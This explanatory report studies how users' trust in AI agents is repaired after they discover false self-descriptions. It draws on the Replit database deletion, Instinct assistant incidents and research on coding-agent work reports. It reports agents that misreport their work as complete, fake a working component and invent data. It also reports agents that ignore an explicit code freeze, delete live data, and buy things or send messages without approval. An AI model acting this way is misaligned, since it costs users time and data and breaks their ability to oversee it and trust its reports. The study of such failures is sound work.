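# Trust repair after users discover an AI agent misdescribed itself

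## What a false self-description is, and what trust repair means

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks for users with tools such as a command line, a code editor or a web browser. Most run on large language models. As they work, they also produce text about what they can do, what they did and why they did it, and some of that text is false. Trust repair is anything that someone says or does to restore a user's trust after the user discovers a false self-description, whether an apology, an explanation, a promise or evidence. Much of the vocabulary comes from older research on trust between people in organisations and on pilots' and plant operators' trust in automatic controls.

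Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to change how an online shop calculates sales tax. The agent's final message ends "All tests pass." She accepts the change and spends the afternoon building a refund feature on top of it. A colleague then runs the full test suite, and eleven tests fail. The agent's log shows that it ran only one of the thirty test files. The developer now has to fix the tax calculation and redo two hours of work on refunds. She has also accepted about forty earlier messages from the same agent with similar endings, without checking any of them.

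The sentence about the tests is a completion report, an agent's statement that a piece of work is done, tested or checked. Completion reports are one kind of self-description, which is anything an agent outputs about its abilities, tools, actions or reasons.

### Abilities, work and reasons

An agent can overstate or understate its abilities. Overstatement is the more familiar problem. Some users of programming chatbots asked the assistant whether it could run code or make pictures, and *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) records cases in which the model claimed capabilities it lacked. Understatement gets less attention but can do as much harm. When an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database in July 2025, it told him that a rollback was impossible. The rollback worked, according to posts of his that the news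 site LatestLY reproduced. In a smaller case, described in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent declined to take a screenshot although it had a browser-control tool that could do so. A user who believes a false "I can't" may give up on data that still exists, or do by hand what the agent could have done.

Researchers have studied agents' false claims about the work they did more than any other kind of false self-description, but they define these claims differently. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compare an agent's final response with its transcript. The agent overclaims if it reports work that the transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. This test does not consider the agent's intent or the quality of its work. Advani's *From Confident Closing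 to Silent Failure* (2026) instead compares the claim with the state in which the agent left its environment, and calls a mismatch "false success".

The choice matters because a report can list only real actions and still be false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a server and reported "Done". It had pushed to the project's main repository, but the pull request the user wanted updated tracked a branch in a contributor's separate copy. Checking only whether the listed actions took place would miss this error.

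False claims about an agent's reasons are the hardest to catch. Fortune (2025) reported that after the Replit deletion, the agent's output gave "panicking" at empty database queries as part of the explanation. A log can show which commands ran, but not whether panic was a reason for them. Smyth and colleagues treat false reasons as a separate problem from overclaiming, and cite earlier experiments in which models' written explanations left out what had driven the answer. Users may therefore go a long time without discovering that an agent's stated reasons are false, which is why most evidence about discovered falsehoods concerns claims about the work an agent did.

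### What a user thinks and what a user does

Trust, reliance and mental model are easy to run together, and an experiment that measures one of them may reveal little about the others.

Trust is an expectation that the agent will do what it should. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's widely cited 2004 review in *Human Factors*, treats trust as an attitude, following a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. Researchers measure trust by asking people for ratings.

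Reliance is behaviour, such as delegating a task, accepting the output or skipping a check. It doesn't always match trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a developer with a deadline may accept a report that she half doubts. Researchers measure reliance by watching what people do. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) had 160 people estimate the calories in a plate of food from a picture, with an AI agent's help, and choose whether to rely on the agent or on themselves. They measured participants' subjective trust separately, and they use the term "inconsistency" for relying on the party one trusts less. With a coding agent, the corresponding observation is whether the user reruns the tests after reading that they pass.

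A mental model is the user's working picture of what the agent can do, how it works and when it fails. An accurate one lets an operator understand and predict an automated system's behaviour (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018), so the direct way to measure it is to ask users for predictions and compare them with what the system does. Users' requests are also evidence of what they believe, since someone who asks a chatbot to run a script probably thinks that it can. The developer in the example might end up with a more precise mental model ("it runs only the test file next to the code it edited") or a vaguer one ("it lies"), and her trust rating could drop by the same two points in both cases.

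What is trust based on, then? Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, reviewed the literature on people at work and settled on three grounds:

- Ability is the set of skills that lets someone perform in a particular domain. It does not carry over: a good analyst may be a poor choice to call an important customer.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive.
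- Integrity is the perception that the other party keeps to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Consistent conduct feeds it, and so does a match between words and actions.

Mayer and colleagues wrote about parties that others see as acting by choice, and whether software has integrity in any deeper sense is debatable. Lee and See avoided the question by translating the three grounds for trust into terms for machines: performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). This translation loses little for an autopilot, but it loses more for an agent that describes its own conduct, because the agent's words can fail to match its actions.

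The same false statement can therefore damage different grounds for trust, depending on how the user explains it. If the developer concludes that the agent lost track of which tests it had run, the failure is a competence violation, meaning that she attributes it to a lack of ability. If she concludes that the agent wrote whatever would get the change accepted, it is an integrity violation, meaning that she attributes it to dishonesty or broken principles. Neither label depends on what happened inside the model. The difference may still matter a lot for repair, since between people a lie can do more lasting damage than a mistake.

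### Why a false report is not just another error

If the agent had written "one test file passes, I did not run the others", the tax code would have been just as broken, but the developer would have run the suite, found the eleven failures and lost perhaps half an hour. Unlike an ordinary error, a false completion report takes away her means of finding errors, because she was using the report to decide where to look.

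Mayer and colleagues observed in 1995 that trust has to replace supervision in self-directed teams because managers cannot watch everyone. Lee and See applied the point to automation. Delegating to agents makes trust even more necessary. Yang and colleagues note that developers hand off a task and come back to a report, which becomes the main account of what changed. Later agents that pick up the same work also depend on such records.

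In benchmark tests, agents' reports on their own work often left out gaps or failures. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files in five scenarios and counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. It disclosed the gap in 152 of those runs, about one in five, and otherwise either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. Advani found a similar pattern on AppWorld, a benchmark of personal-app tasks, where 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success among agent designs that produce an explicit completion signal. These rates come from benchmark tasks, so they don't show how often users encounter the problem, but they suggest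 that a reassuring report is least informative when the user most needs it.

A false "All tests pass" also gives the developer reason to doubt the agent's forty earlier messages and everything built on them, whereas a fault in the tax code casts doubt only on that code.

### When a check pays

Nobody can check everything, or there would be no point in delegating. Let p be the chance that a report is false, L the loss if the user misses the falsehood, and c the cost of checking. A user who never checks loses p × L per report on average. A user who checks pays c each time and, if the check is reliable, avoids the loss. Checking pays when

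p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L.

In the example, the full test suite takes 5 minutes, and the missed failure led to 120 minutes of refund work. The threshold is 5/120 = 1/24, or about 4.2%. If more than one report in 24 is false, the developer should run the suite every time. L covers only the extra loss from finding out late, since she would have had to fix the tax code anyway. If the check catches only half of all false reports, the threshold doubles to about 8.3%.

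The threshold moves a great deal with the situation:

| Check | c | L | Pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance at the saved test output before building on a change | 1 min | 120 min | 0.8% |
| Rerun the test suite before building on a change | 5 min | 120 min | 4.2% |
| Read the whole change line by line | 30 min | 120 min | 25% |
| Rerun the test suite for a throwaway script | 5 min | 10 min | 50% |

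Yang and colleagues provide a base rate to compare with these numbers. They annotated 435 work reports from randomly sampled sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of logs that developers agreed to make public, and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. That is almost nine times the threshold in the example, but it is too high to use as p directly. An unsupported claim is not always false, some of the claims concern the software's behaviour rather than the agent's own work, and an error such as a miscounted to-do list does not waste two hours of anyone's time. Even so, p stays above 4.2% unless roughly eight in nine of those reports contain nothing worse than harmless slips. Rerunning the tests therefore seems well worth the time for a developer who is about to build on the result.

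The rule makes Lee and See's general idea of calibrated trust concrete. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and can lead to disuse. They also describe the specificity of trust, the degree to which it attaches to a particular function rather than the whole system. A user therefore needs a separate p for each kind of claim, since an agent may be unreliable about tests but entirely reliable about which files it renamed. Appropriate reliance means accepting an agent's claims when that is warranted and checking or rejecting them when it is not. In practice, the user checks claims where p × L exceeds c and accepts the rest without checking.

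After a discovery, a user can adjust their trust wrongly in two ways. The first, overcorrection, is distrusting the agent more than the falsehood warrants, or distrusting other systems without good reason. Suppose one in 500 of the agent's claims about renamed files is wrong, and each wrong claim wastes 10 minutes of a developer's time. The expected loss is a little over a second per claim, so a developer who now spends 5 minutes verifying each one has overcorrected. So has a developer who stops using an unrelated translation tool because the agent gave a false test report, unless the tool and the agent share whatever caused the false report.

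Relapse is a return to earlier, unchecked reliance although the agent has not become more reliable. If one in ten of its test reports is still false, the developer loses an average of 12 minutes per unchecked report, while a check takes 5. Dropping the check after three weeks without incident is then a relapse, even if she feels comfortable doing so. It would be appropriate to stop checking if the agent's maker had changed the product so that only 1% of such reports were false, because the expected loss would then be 1.2 minutes. An observer who sees only that she has stopped checking cannot tell whether she has relapsed without knowing how often the reports are false. Her own estimate of that rate should rise after the discovery, by an amount that depends on what she had already seen of the agent's record.

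Trust repair can act on different parts of this calculation. An apology by itself can change the user's estimate of p, but not p, L or c. A promise lowers p if the agent's behaviour changes. Attaching the test output to the message lowers c. If reading the output takes 30 seconds, the threshold in the example drops from 4.2% to about 0.4%, and it makes sense for the developer to check nearly everything. If an experiment recorded only trust ratings, an apology would count as a success whenever the ratings recovered, even if the agent kept producing false reports at the same rate and its users had stopped checking.

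## The Replit database deletion of July 2025 and a user who came back

Jason Lemkin invests in software start-ups and runs SaaStr, a community for their founders. In July 2025 he was building an app for that community on Replit, a platform where users describe the software they want and an agent writes the code, sets up the database and puts the result online. He posted about the work on X as he went. According to his posts, his company's account and press coverage, he caught the agent misdescribing itself several times in little more than a week, declared that he would never trust the product again, and kept using it.

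### Nine days of building

Lemkin spent more than 100 hours on the app. He began posting about it on July 13, which was day 4 by his count, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. ("Vibe coding" means building software by telling an AI system what you want, with little attention to the code itself.)

The trouble began before the agent deleted the database on day 8. In a post quoted by Dhaka Stream, Lemkin complained that the agent had built "a parallel, fake algo without telling me", so that the app looked as if it still worked. Gizmodo's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* reports that on day 7 the agent's output described its own conduct as "lazy and deceptive" and included an apology for doing what Lemkin had explicitly told it not to do.

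The first attempt to repair trust in this case was an apology, which came before the failure that made the news. The repair lasted about a day. Lemkin had caught the agent faking a working component, but the apology did not change what the agent could do, and it could still write to his live data.

Lemkin relied mainly on instructions to protect the code. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything, and the account on SaaStr's own site says he gave eleven separate warnings in capital letters. SaaStr concluded that Replit's architecture made it impossible to enforce a true freeze. It also complained that the platform had no mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking changes to the code, and admitted that its own team had not realised the app used a single database for both testing and live use. Lemkin had therefore misunderstood the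 platform as well as the agent, and he could have corrected his misunderstanding of the platform without catching the agent in a falsehood.

The deletion removed 1,206 executive records and 1,196 company profiles. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent fabricated reports and user data afterwards. A Leo's Lightbulbs newsletter item, *Oopsie Replit AI Deletes Massive Amounts of Code and Data*, puts the number of invented user accounts at about 4,000. In its account, SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion but does not mention invented accounts, so their number and timing are less certain than the deletion itself.

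### The claim that nothing could be restored

Lemkin then needed to know whether he could get the data back. According to SaaStr, the agent denied that Replit had a rollback function and claimed to have "destroyed all database versions". In Fortune's milder version, the agent said a rollback would not work in this situation. The claim was false in both versions, and Lemkin recovered the data.

Lemkin at first believed the agent's claim, which SaaStr's account says "nearly convinced" the team that the data was gone for good. The Stack, a technology news site sceptical of the whole affair, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. In its view, Lemkin had simply not read the manual. SaaStr similarly attributes the agent's error to its lack of access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

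The check would have taken little time. Suppose that replacing each lost record takes one minute, so replacing all 2,402 takes 40 hours, and that finding the rollback page in the guide takes ten minutes. By the rule from the previous section, checking is worthwhile if the chance that the agent is wrong exceeds 10/2,402, or about 0.4%. Lemkin had already caught the agent faking a component, so his estimate should have been far above that. It's understandable that he didn't do this calculation, though, because the claim was bad news and people tend to look for dishonesty in good news. The agent also had no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage it had done.

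A false claim that something is impossible also tends to go undiscovered longer than a false claim that something is finished. A developer who reads "All tests pass" will probably run into the broken code eventually, but a user who reads that data can't be recovered stops looking, so nothing exposes the error. Lemkin found out because the data was recovered. Someone who believed a similar claim and rebuilt the records by hand wouldn't know there was anything to report, so public incidents probably undercount this kind of falsehood.

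SaaStr's account lists the agent's claim that the loss was permanent under "AI Deception and Hallucination", which covers both a lie and a mistake, and puts "lied" in quotation marks at the start. Lemkin told Fortune that the agent might have made the answer up or might not have known about the recovery options. The second explanation fits better, because an agent trying to hide a deletion would gain nothing by insisting that the loss was permanent. The fake algorithm, however, made a broken app look healthy, and a user could reasonably treat it as an integrity violation. Much of the coverage treated the two as one cover-up. A user who does the same will expect the agent to slant everything in its own favour, and so will keep believing it when it reports bad news.

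### Two apologies

The agent and the company each apologised to Lemkin, and the two apologies had little in common.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to running commands without permission and ignoring his instructions, and called this "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also said that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", but the app was about nine days old. Some of the records may have taken longer to collect, though The Stack calls the app a quickly built pet project. Reports also differ on what the agent said it deleted. Dhaka Stream, relaying PCMag, quotes it as saying "the entire codebase", whereas Lemkin's posts and SaaStr's account say database. The error may have been the agent's or a reporter's.

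This looks quite good as an apology. It accepts blame, names the broken instruction and doesn't shift responsibility to the user. But it is also a self-description, and at least one part of it was wrong. "Months of work" exaggerated the loss, as the claim about destroyed database versions had. Experiments on the wording of apologies measure how people react to such messages, not whether the messages are true. Lemkin had some reason to believe the admission that the agent had ignored the freeze, because he could see for himself that the data was gone, but he had no such reason to believe the parts he could not check.

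Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and that his team had worked over the weekend on a fix. Leo's Lightbulbs reports that he also apologised publicly and refunded Lemkin, and that a company spokesperson later attributed the behaviour to model "hallucinations". Masad said Replit had begun to separate development databases from live ones. It was also working on a staging environment, where developers try out changes before release, and a mode for planning without touching the code. He added that Replit had backups and that restoring a project took one click. SaaStr's account lists the one-click restore among the improvements Replit made after the incident, but according to Masad and a guide quoted by The Stack, users could already roll back.

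Each change affects a different part of the user's problem:

| What went wrong | What Replit announced | What it does for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could delete live data | Separate databases, with the agent confined to the development one by default | Makes an accident much less costly |
| The agent ignored the code freeze | A planning-only mode | Lets the user talk to the agent without risking changes; does not enforce a freeze while building goes on |
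| The agent said that no rollback was possible | Access for the agent to Replit's documentation; easier restoring | Should make this false claim rarer, and makes it easier to test |
| The agent built a fake algorithm and reportedly invented users | Nothing specific in the changes that SaaStr and Fortune list | Leaves the chance of a false report about the work roughly where it was |

SaaStr hedges on the third row, writing that the agent would "presumably" now describe recovery options correctly and that better documentation "might" prevent a repeat. The first row is the strongest because it does not depend on the agent telling the truth. If the separation works, even an agent that lies about everything cannot delete the live database during ordinary development.

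The last row matters most for trust in the agent's reports. Replit limited the damage a bad action could do and filled one gap in the agent's knowledge. Neither Masad's statement nor SaaStr's list includes a change that would stop the agent from presenting fake work as real. A user who concluded that the company had fixed the lying would misunderstand what changed.

### From never trusting it again to seven apps

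Lemkin announced the deletion on July 18. Around the same time, he vowed never to trust Replit again, according to Leo's Lightbulbs. On July 23, Fortune quoted him calling the company's changes "good, important steps on a journey" and adding that such apps were "not quite there today" for many commercial uses. In another post, which The Stack reported, he predicted that the tools would be "awesome" within six to nine months. By July 26, eight days after he announced the deletion, he was still using Replit and praising its "mega improvements", according to SFist.

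Lemkin's return to Replit may have been a relapse, but someone can use a tool every day while doubting every report it makes, and his comments to Fortune suggest that he was doing this. He said that all AIs "lie" and that this was "as much a feature as a bug". He thought "the same things would have happened" if he had known this beforehand, except that he would have challenged the agent's claim about the database and found out that it was wrong.

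That part of Lemkin's update is fairly precise, because it concerns one kind of claim, that data is beyond recovery, which can be checked easily. SaaStr's account also recommends verifying an agent's technical statements independently, especially those about recovery, and giving agents few permissions at first and more as they prove reliable. The other part of his update, that all AIs lie, is much looser. It covers products he had not caught making false claims, and it doesn't help him decide which reports to check. A user who took it literally would have to check everything or stop using agents, and Lemkin did neither.

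The fullest account of Lemkin's later use comes from Replit's own marketing, in a customer story titled *Jason Lemkin Transforms SaaStr with Replit*. It lists seven apps "in production" in three months, including a calculator of start-up valuations that people had used 334,835 times in 30 days and a tool that scores more than 4,000 speaker applications a year for SaaStr's events. The scoring tool replaced an agency that had charged at least $200,000 a year. Lemkin calls Replit "the coolest and most addictive application" he has used in a decade and tells readers not to be sceptical anymore.

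The story doesn't mention the deletion. The page is undated, but in it Lemkin says he took up AI-powered development 100 days earlier. If he was counting from the same start as in his posts on X, day 1 was July 10 and the interview took place around the middle of October 2025, which puts the deletion in the second week of the period the story covers. The headline figure is also generous, since one of the seven apps was still in development at the time of the interview. The quotations and usage figures may well be accurate, but Replit chose what to include and, because it sells the agent, had an obvious interest in leaving out the week when the agent deleted a customer's data. The story is reasonable evidence that Lemkin kept building on Replit, but it is poor evidence of how much he trusted it, and it doesn't describe how he checked its work.

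He says that users get better at Replit and "need to know what is easy and what is hard", and he advises starting with something simple. This suggests that he understood the agent's abilities in more detail than he had in July. He also says that the speaker tool is better than the agency and that "90% of it is better". He may have compared its results with those of the old process, or this may only be his impression. The story doesn't cover how often he reads the agent's logs, whether he has tried a restore since, or whether he tests an app before announcing it.

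Some of Lemkin's use of Replit after July 2025 was just old behaviour resuming, because his reasons for choosing it had not changed. He wanted to go from an idea to a running app in one place, with the database and hosting included. He was also tired of depending on developers, two of whom had quit in a row while working on his WordPress site. Leaving Replit would have meant setting up the database and hosting himself or hiring someone to do it. He could have kept relying on Replit without trusting it, because every alternative required more work or money.

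On the evidence, his return to the platform looks defensible. Separate databases made the worst outcome of July much less likely, even if the agent's reports were no more accurate than before. Going back to accepting those reports unchecked would count as a relapse, but nothing he or Replit published settles whether he did. His use of the platform also seems somewhat at odds with SaaStr's own advice to use such tools for prototypes and non-critical apps until the industry matures, since a system that replaces a $200,000 agency and scores thousands of real applicants seems to be more than a prototype. But scoring a speaker badly does less damage than deleting a database, and SaaStr may have had a person review close decisions.

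The user's vow never to trust Replit again is weak evidence of what he did. He made it in public, at the worst moment, and it described his attitude to a product that changed within days. A survey of his trust in Replit on July 18 and again on July 26 would probably have recorded a collapse and a strong recovery, but a count of his hours on the platform might have shown hardly any change.

### Instinct users who pulled back

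Other users have reacted to unwelcome surprises by withdrawing access or leaving. Press reports from September 2026, drawing on Business Insider, describe two users of Instinct, a start-up's personal assistant that works by text message and can book flights, make purchases and manage email. Instinct gave one of them a false account of how it had logged in, and he said afterwards that he could not grant it access to anything that matters. The other was alarmed by a login request from abroad and deleted the app.

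The first user's reaction is similar in one way to the change Replit made. He could not make the agent's statements more accurate, so he limited the harm a false one could do. Lemkin could test a claim about rollback by attempting one, but someone who wants to know how an assistant got into an account may have to rely on the assistant's word or on whatever the account provider shows. When checking takes more effort than the task is worth, it is more practical to keep the agent away from bank accounts and work email. The user then loses most of the product's usefulness, since an assistant without a calendar or a payment card can do very little. The second user gave up all of it. The request may have had an innocent cause, such as the location of the company's servers, but deleting the app was an easy way to be safe.

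Withdrawing access can also fail, so a user who disconnects an AI agent still has to check whether the disconnection worked. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI systems, lists a case from August 2026 in which the assistant Instinct reportedly summarised emails it had retained after an AI product founder disconnected its access to Google. Another Instinct entry describes a woman who disconnected her email account after the assistant sent a message she had not approved. If the first report is right, she would have limited what Instinct could read from then on, but not necessarily what it already held.

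Annica Benning's experience was milder. She is a communications professional in San Francisco who had been using Instinct for about a month when Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* described her case. The assistant had bought her a bikini without her approval and booked a dinner on an evening when it had information that she was busy. She said it worked perfectly 90% of the time. The purchase, at least, involved no false self-description, but her account shows how a user can form a useful mental model after a failure. She explained that Instinct sends an approval link for credit card purchases, and that this one slipped through because she was paying with store credit. She could now watch for store credit purchases and leave the rest to the assistant.

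Lemkin may have stayed when at least one Instinct user left because he had put in more than 100 hours and had an app he wanted to finish, and because Replit's chief executive answered him publicly within days. An ordinary customer who reports a strange login request is unlikely to get a weekend of engineering work. Replit also had a different type of access. It had the data of an app Lemkin had just built, whereas a personal assistant may hold someone's email and payment details, which a separate development database would not protect.

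Those explanations are plausible, but a handful of cases cannot confirm any of them. Within about a week, Lemkin received apologies from the agent and the chief executive, a refund, several changes to the product, and his data back. Any of these could have kept him on the platform, or he might have stayed anyway. His posts are an incomplete record of what he thought and did, because he was writing for an audience and, as The Stack points out, did not post all his prompts or the full sequence of events. Journalists also write about deletions and break-ins far more readily than about a person who catches a false report and reruns the tests. Session logs give a better idea of how often that happens.

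Even the decision to leave is hard to interpret without knowing how many people leave anyway. According to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*, Instinct says that around half of the people who sign up still use its assistant at least once a week after the first month. The other half stopped or cut back for various reasons, so some of those who leave after catching the assistant in a falsehood would have left regardless. The figure also rests on a small group of early users. The number of users was growing by about 10% a day, and if that rate had held for 30 days, only about one in 17 would have joined early enough to count. Those early users had come through a friend's invitation or a hand-picked waiting list, which may have made them more forgiving than later ones.

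## What users of coding agents do after a false report: session logs and a survey

Some developers publish complete logs of their work with coding agents. Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 such sessions, from 1,639 software projects, for cases where a developer objected to something the agent had done. The logs record what developers typed at the time, so they don't depend on memory. But they contain no trust ratings and don't show what developers did outside the chat.

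### How the researchers found pushback

Most of the sessions (14,789) were chats that developers had saved as text files with a tool called SpecStory and added to public projects on GitHub. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, the collection that Yang and colleagues sampled in their study of work reports. In about 12,200 sessions, the developer worked with the agent inside a code editor such as Cursor. The rest took place on the command line, where people tend to give agents larger jobs.

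A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session whole, because a complaint may only make sense alongside an earlier instruction. For each breakdown it produced a description, quotations and a confidence level. When the researchers read 100 of these records, they found two recurring mistakes. GPT-5.4 had flagged conduct that the developer never objected to, and failures that the log could neither confirm nor rule out. The researchers therefore ran every record through the model again, with instructions to reject any that the quotations did not support. This left 16,118 of 29,896 records (53.9%).

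Two experts then checked 200 of the remaining episodes. Every quotation appeared word for word in the original session, and the experts judged 93% of the episodes to be genuine. In a separate check of 30 sessions, two annotators gave the search an average of 1.77 out of 2 for completeness. The model's labels for what went wrong were less reliable, matching the experts' in 84% of a sample of 100.

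The strict filter probably removed some of the most relevant cases. In more than a third of the rejected records, about 4,900, the agent had supposedly not carried out an action, but the log showed too little of its activity to confirm this. Some of these records presumably involved false completion reports. The data also exclude developers who noticed a false report and fixed the code without objecting, because only a visible objection counted as an episode.

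### False reports in the logs

Inaccurate self-reporting appears in about 3,640 of the episodes (22.58%). The category includes false claims of success, reports of actions the agent never took and exaggerated accounts of how much it covered. Only violations of an explicit constraint (38.33%) and misreadings of what the developer wanted (26.95%) are more common. An episode can fall into more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

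In one session, a developer asked the agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten items were complete. When the developer then tried to add an IP address, the database returned an error because a column was missing. The developer evidently had doubts when requesting the recheck, but asking the agent to check its own work produces another completion report, and the error appeared when the developer used the feature.

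Developers probably don't comment on most unreliable reports. If every session in the larger collection had contained one work report, the 37.24% rate from Yang and colleagues' study would imply about 7,700 unreliable reports, roughly twice the number of episodes in which a developer objected to one. The comparison is crude, partly because some sessions contain no work report, but it suggests that the logs capture the discoveries that annoyed someone enough to complain.

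The logs also contain little evidence of why agents misreport their work. GPT-5.4 labelled the cause as impossible to determine in 48.17% of the false reports. Developers often have little more information, so they must often be guessing whether a false report is a competence violation or an integrity violation.

Tang and colleagues report that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The increase is statistically significant when they pool all sessions. The share also rose within editor sessions and within command-line sessions, but neither trend was significant. A shift towards command-line work could produce much of the pooled increase, because inaccurate self-reporting accounts for 26.66% of episodes on the command line and 20.36% in editor sessions, and the command-line sessions cluster late in the period. If command-line work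 had grown from 10% to 70% of all episodes, the overall share would have risen from 21.0% to 24.8% with no change in either setting.

Over the same months, episodes per developer message fell. So although false reports made up a growing share of episodes, developers may well have met fewer of them per message in 2026 than in early 2025. The changing mix of command-line and editor sessions complicates this trend as well, because command-line sessions had 0.051 episodes per message and editor sessions had 0.132.

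Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 1,504 episodes of all kinds, or 9.33%. In 1,376 of those (91.49%), the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. In 83 the developer took over, and in 45 the agent corrected itself. The method nearly guarantees a high share of fixes after pushback, because an episode entered the data only if a developer had objected. An agent that corrected its own false report before anyone complained would not be counted. The figure shows that objecting sometimes works, but it can't show how often agents correct themselves or how often objecting fails.

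The researchers also classify 90.50% of episodes as affecting only "effort/trust", but they did not measure trust. The label means that the developer spent attention on misleading output and the system was not damaged.

### The next session

When a session contained an episode of trouble, the next session in the same project contained one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without trouble. Each of the seven kinds of trouble, including false reports, also recurred in the next session that had trouble more often than expected by chance.

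There are several possible reasons, and the logs don't show which ones apply. The project may be hard for the agent, or the developer may usually work in long sessions, which leave more room for something to go wrong. A developer who has just caught a false report may also check more closely and complain more, making the agent seem worse in the next session even if it hasn't changed.

Starting a new session does not reset the risk. In the tax example from earlier, rerunning the tests was worthwhile if more than 4.2% of reports were false. Suppose a developer skipped the check because she believed the rate was 3%. If the ratio between 0.519 and 0.336 applied to false test reports, a bad session should raise her estimate to about 4.6%, and she should start checking. The ratio comes from all kinds of trouble, so the exact numbers mean little, but a modest change can matter to someone near the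 threshold.

These probabilities describe only people who came back after a false report. The logs don't show whether the others stopped using the agent, finished the project, or stopped saving their chats.

### From Reddit posts to 73 experienced users

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked users directly about failures. They began with 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and looked for "delegation failures", cases where an agent carried out a task in a way the user did not expect. They sorted 120 posts by hand, then used a language model to search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed until no new ones turned up. They ended with 23 kinds in seven groups.

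An automatic classifier then found 4,367 posts that described such failures, with 6,623 separate instances. It was built to avoid false alarms, so it missed about a third of the cases that human readers would have marked. The misrepresentation group made up 17.3% of the instances:

| Kind | What the agent gets wrong | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | What it did | 679 | 10.3% |
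| Environment | Which files or services exist, or what state they are in | 213 | 3.2% |
| Tooling | Which tools and abilities it has | 204 | 3.1% |
| Reference | What a source or a line of code that it points to contains | 52 | 0.8% |

Execution misrepresentation is closest to a false completion report, while tooling misrepresentation covers false claims about abilities. The shares show how often people post about each failure, which isn't proportional to how often they run into it. When Mittal and colleagues later asked experienced users which failures they had run into, the ranking had practically no correlation with the Reddit ranking (0.031, where 1 would be a perfect match).

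In July and August 2026, they recruited heavy users of agents for that survey. The 73 who finished rated their use at an average of 4.73 out of 5, and 45% worked in software engineering. Each person read five scenarios of about 150 words, each based on real Reddit posts and showing a different kind of failure. For each, they said whether they had experienced that kind of failure and rated on five-point scales how serious it was, how easy it was to notice and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks again. This produced 365 ratings, with 14 to 17 people rating each kind.

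Before showing any scenarios, the researchers asked participants to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it. Users who estimate from memory how often an agent has misreported its work are therefore likely to be wrong, and they probably overcount the most memorable failures.

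### Claims about tools and claims about work

Participants rated tooling misrepresentation 1.83 for severity, where 1 meant "not at all serious" and 2 "slightly serious", which made it one of the mildest of the 23 kinds of failure. Execution misrepresentation was more severe and harder to notice than average. Only bypassing security controls (4.24) and exposing private information (4.14) stood out as significantly more severe than the rest. Of these two, only bypassing security controls also stood out as a reason not to delegate again.

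The scenarios help explain the gap. In one about tools, an assistant said it could not create calendar events, although it had booked meetings the week before, and then created the event a few messages later. The user lost a few minutes and could see that the claim was false. In one about work, GitHub Copilot's agent reported that it had created a new file and updated three others, but the new file was empty and the other three were unchanged. The user redid the work and then had to recheck every other success message from the session.

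The mild rating is no reason to feel reassured when an agent says that lost data can't be recovered, as Replit's did. Most people's experience of "I can't do that" involves a calendar or an email, where they may be right not to mind it. They may still be unprepared for the rare case in which it matters.

Across all 23 kinds of failure, people tended to give higher severity ratings to those they expected to be harder to notice (the correlation between ease of noticing and severity was −0.61). This fits the calculation of whether checking is worth the effort, since the loss grows for as long as a false report goes unnoticed.

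### Why experienced failures seemed less serious

People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as less serious than people who had only imagined it. The gap was 0.60 points on a five-point scale compared with those who found the failure plausible, and 0.84 compared with those who thought it would not happen to them. People who had experienced a failure were also more willing to delegate again, by 0.87 and 0.98 points respectively. These gaps are large, but they pool all 23 kinds of failure, and only four of those concern misrepresentation.

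The two groups were rating different things, so the result doesn't establish that discovering a falsehood does less damage than one would expect. Mittal and colleagues asked people who had experienced a failure to rate their own most recent incident, and everyone else to rate a hypothetical one taken from Reddit, where people are more likely to post about a wiped database than about a file that needed redoing. The researchers connect their result to a known pattern in studies of risky choice, in which people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk when they have lived with it. But the two groups may not have been rating the same risks.

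Part of the result for noticeability may come from the question itself, because only people who had noticed a false report could say they had experienced one.

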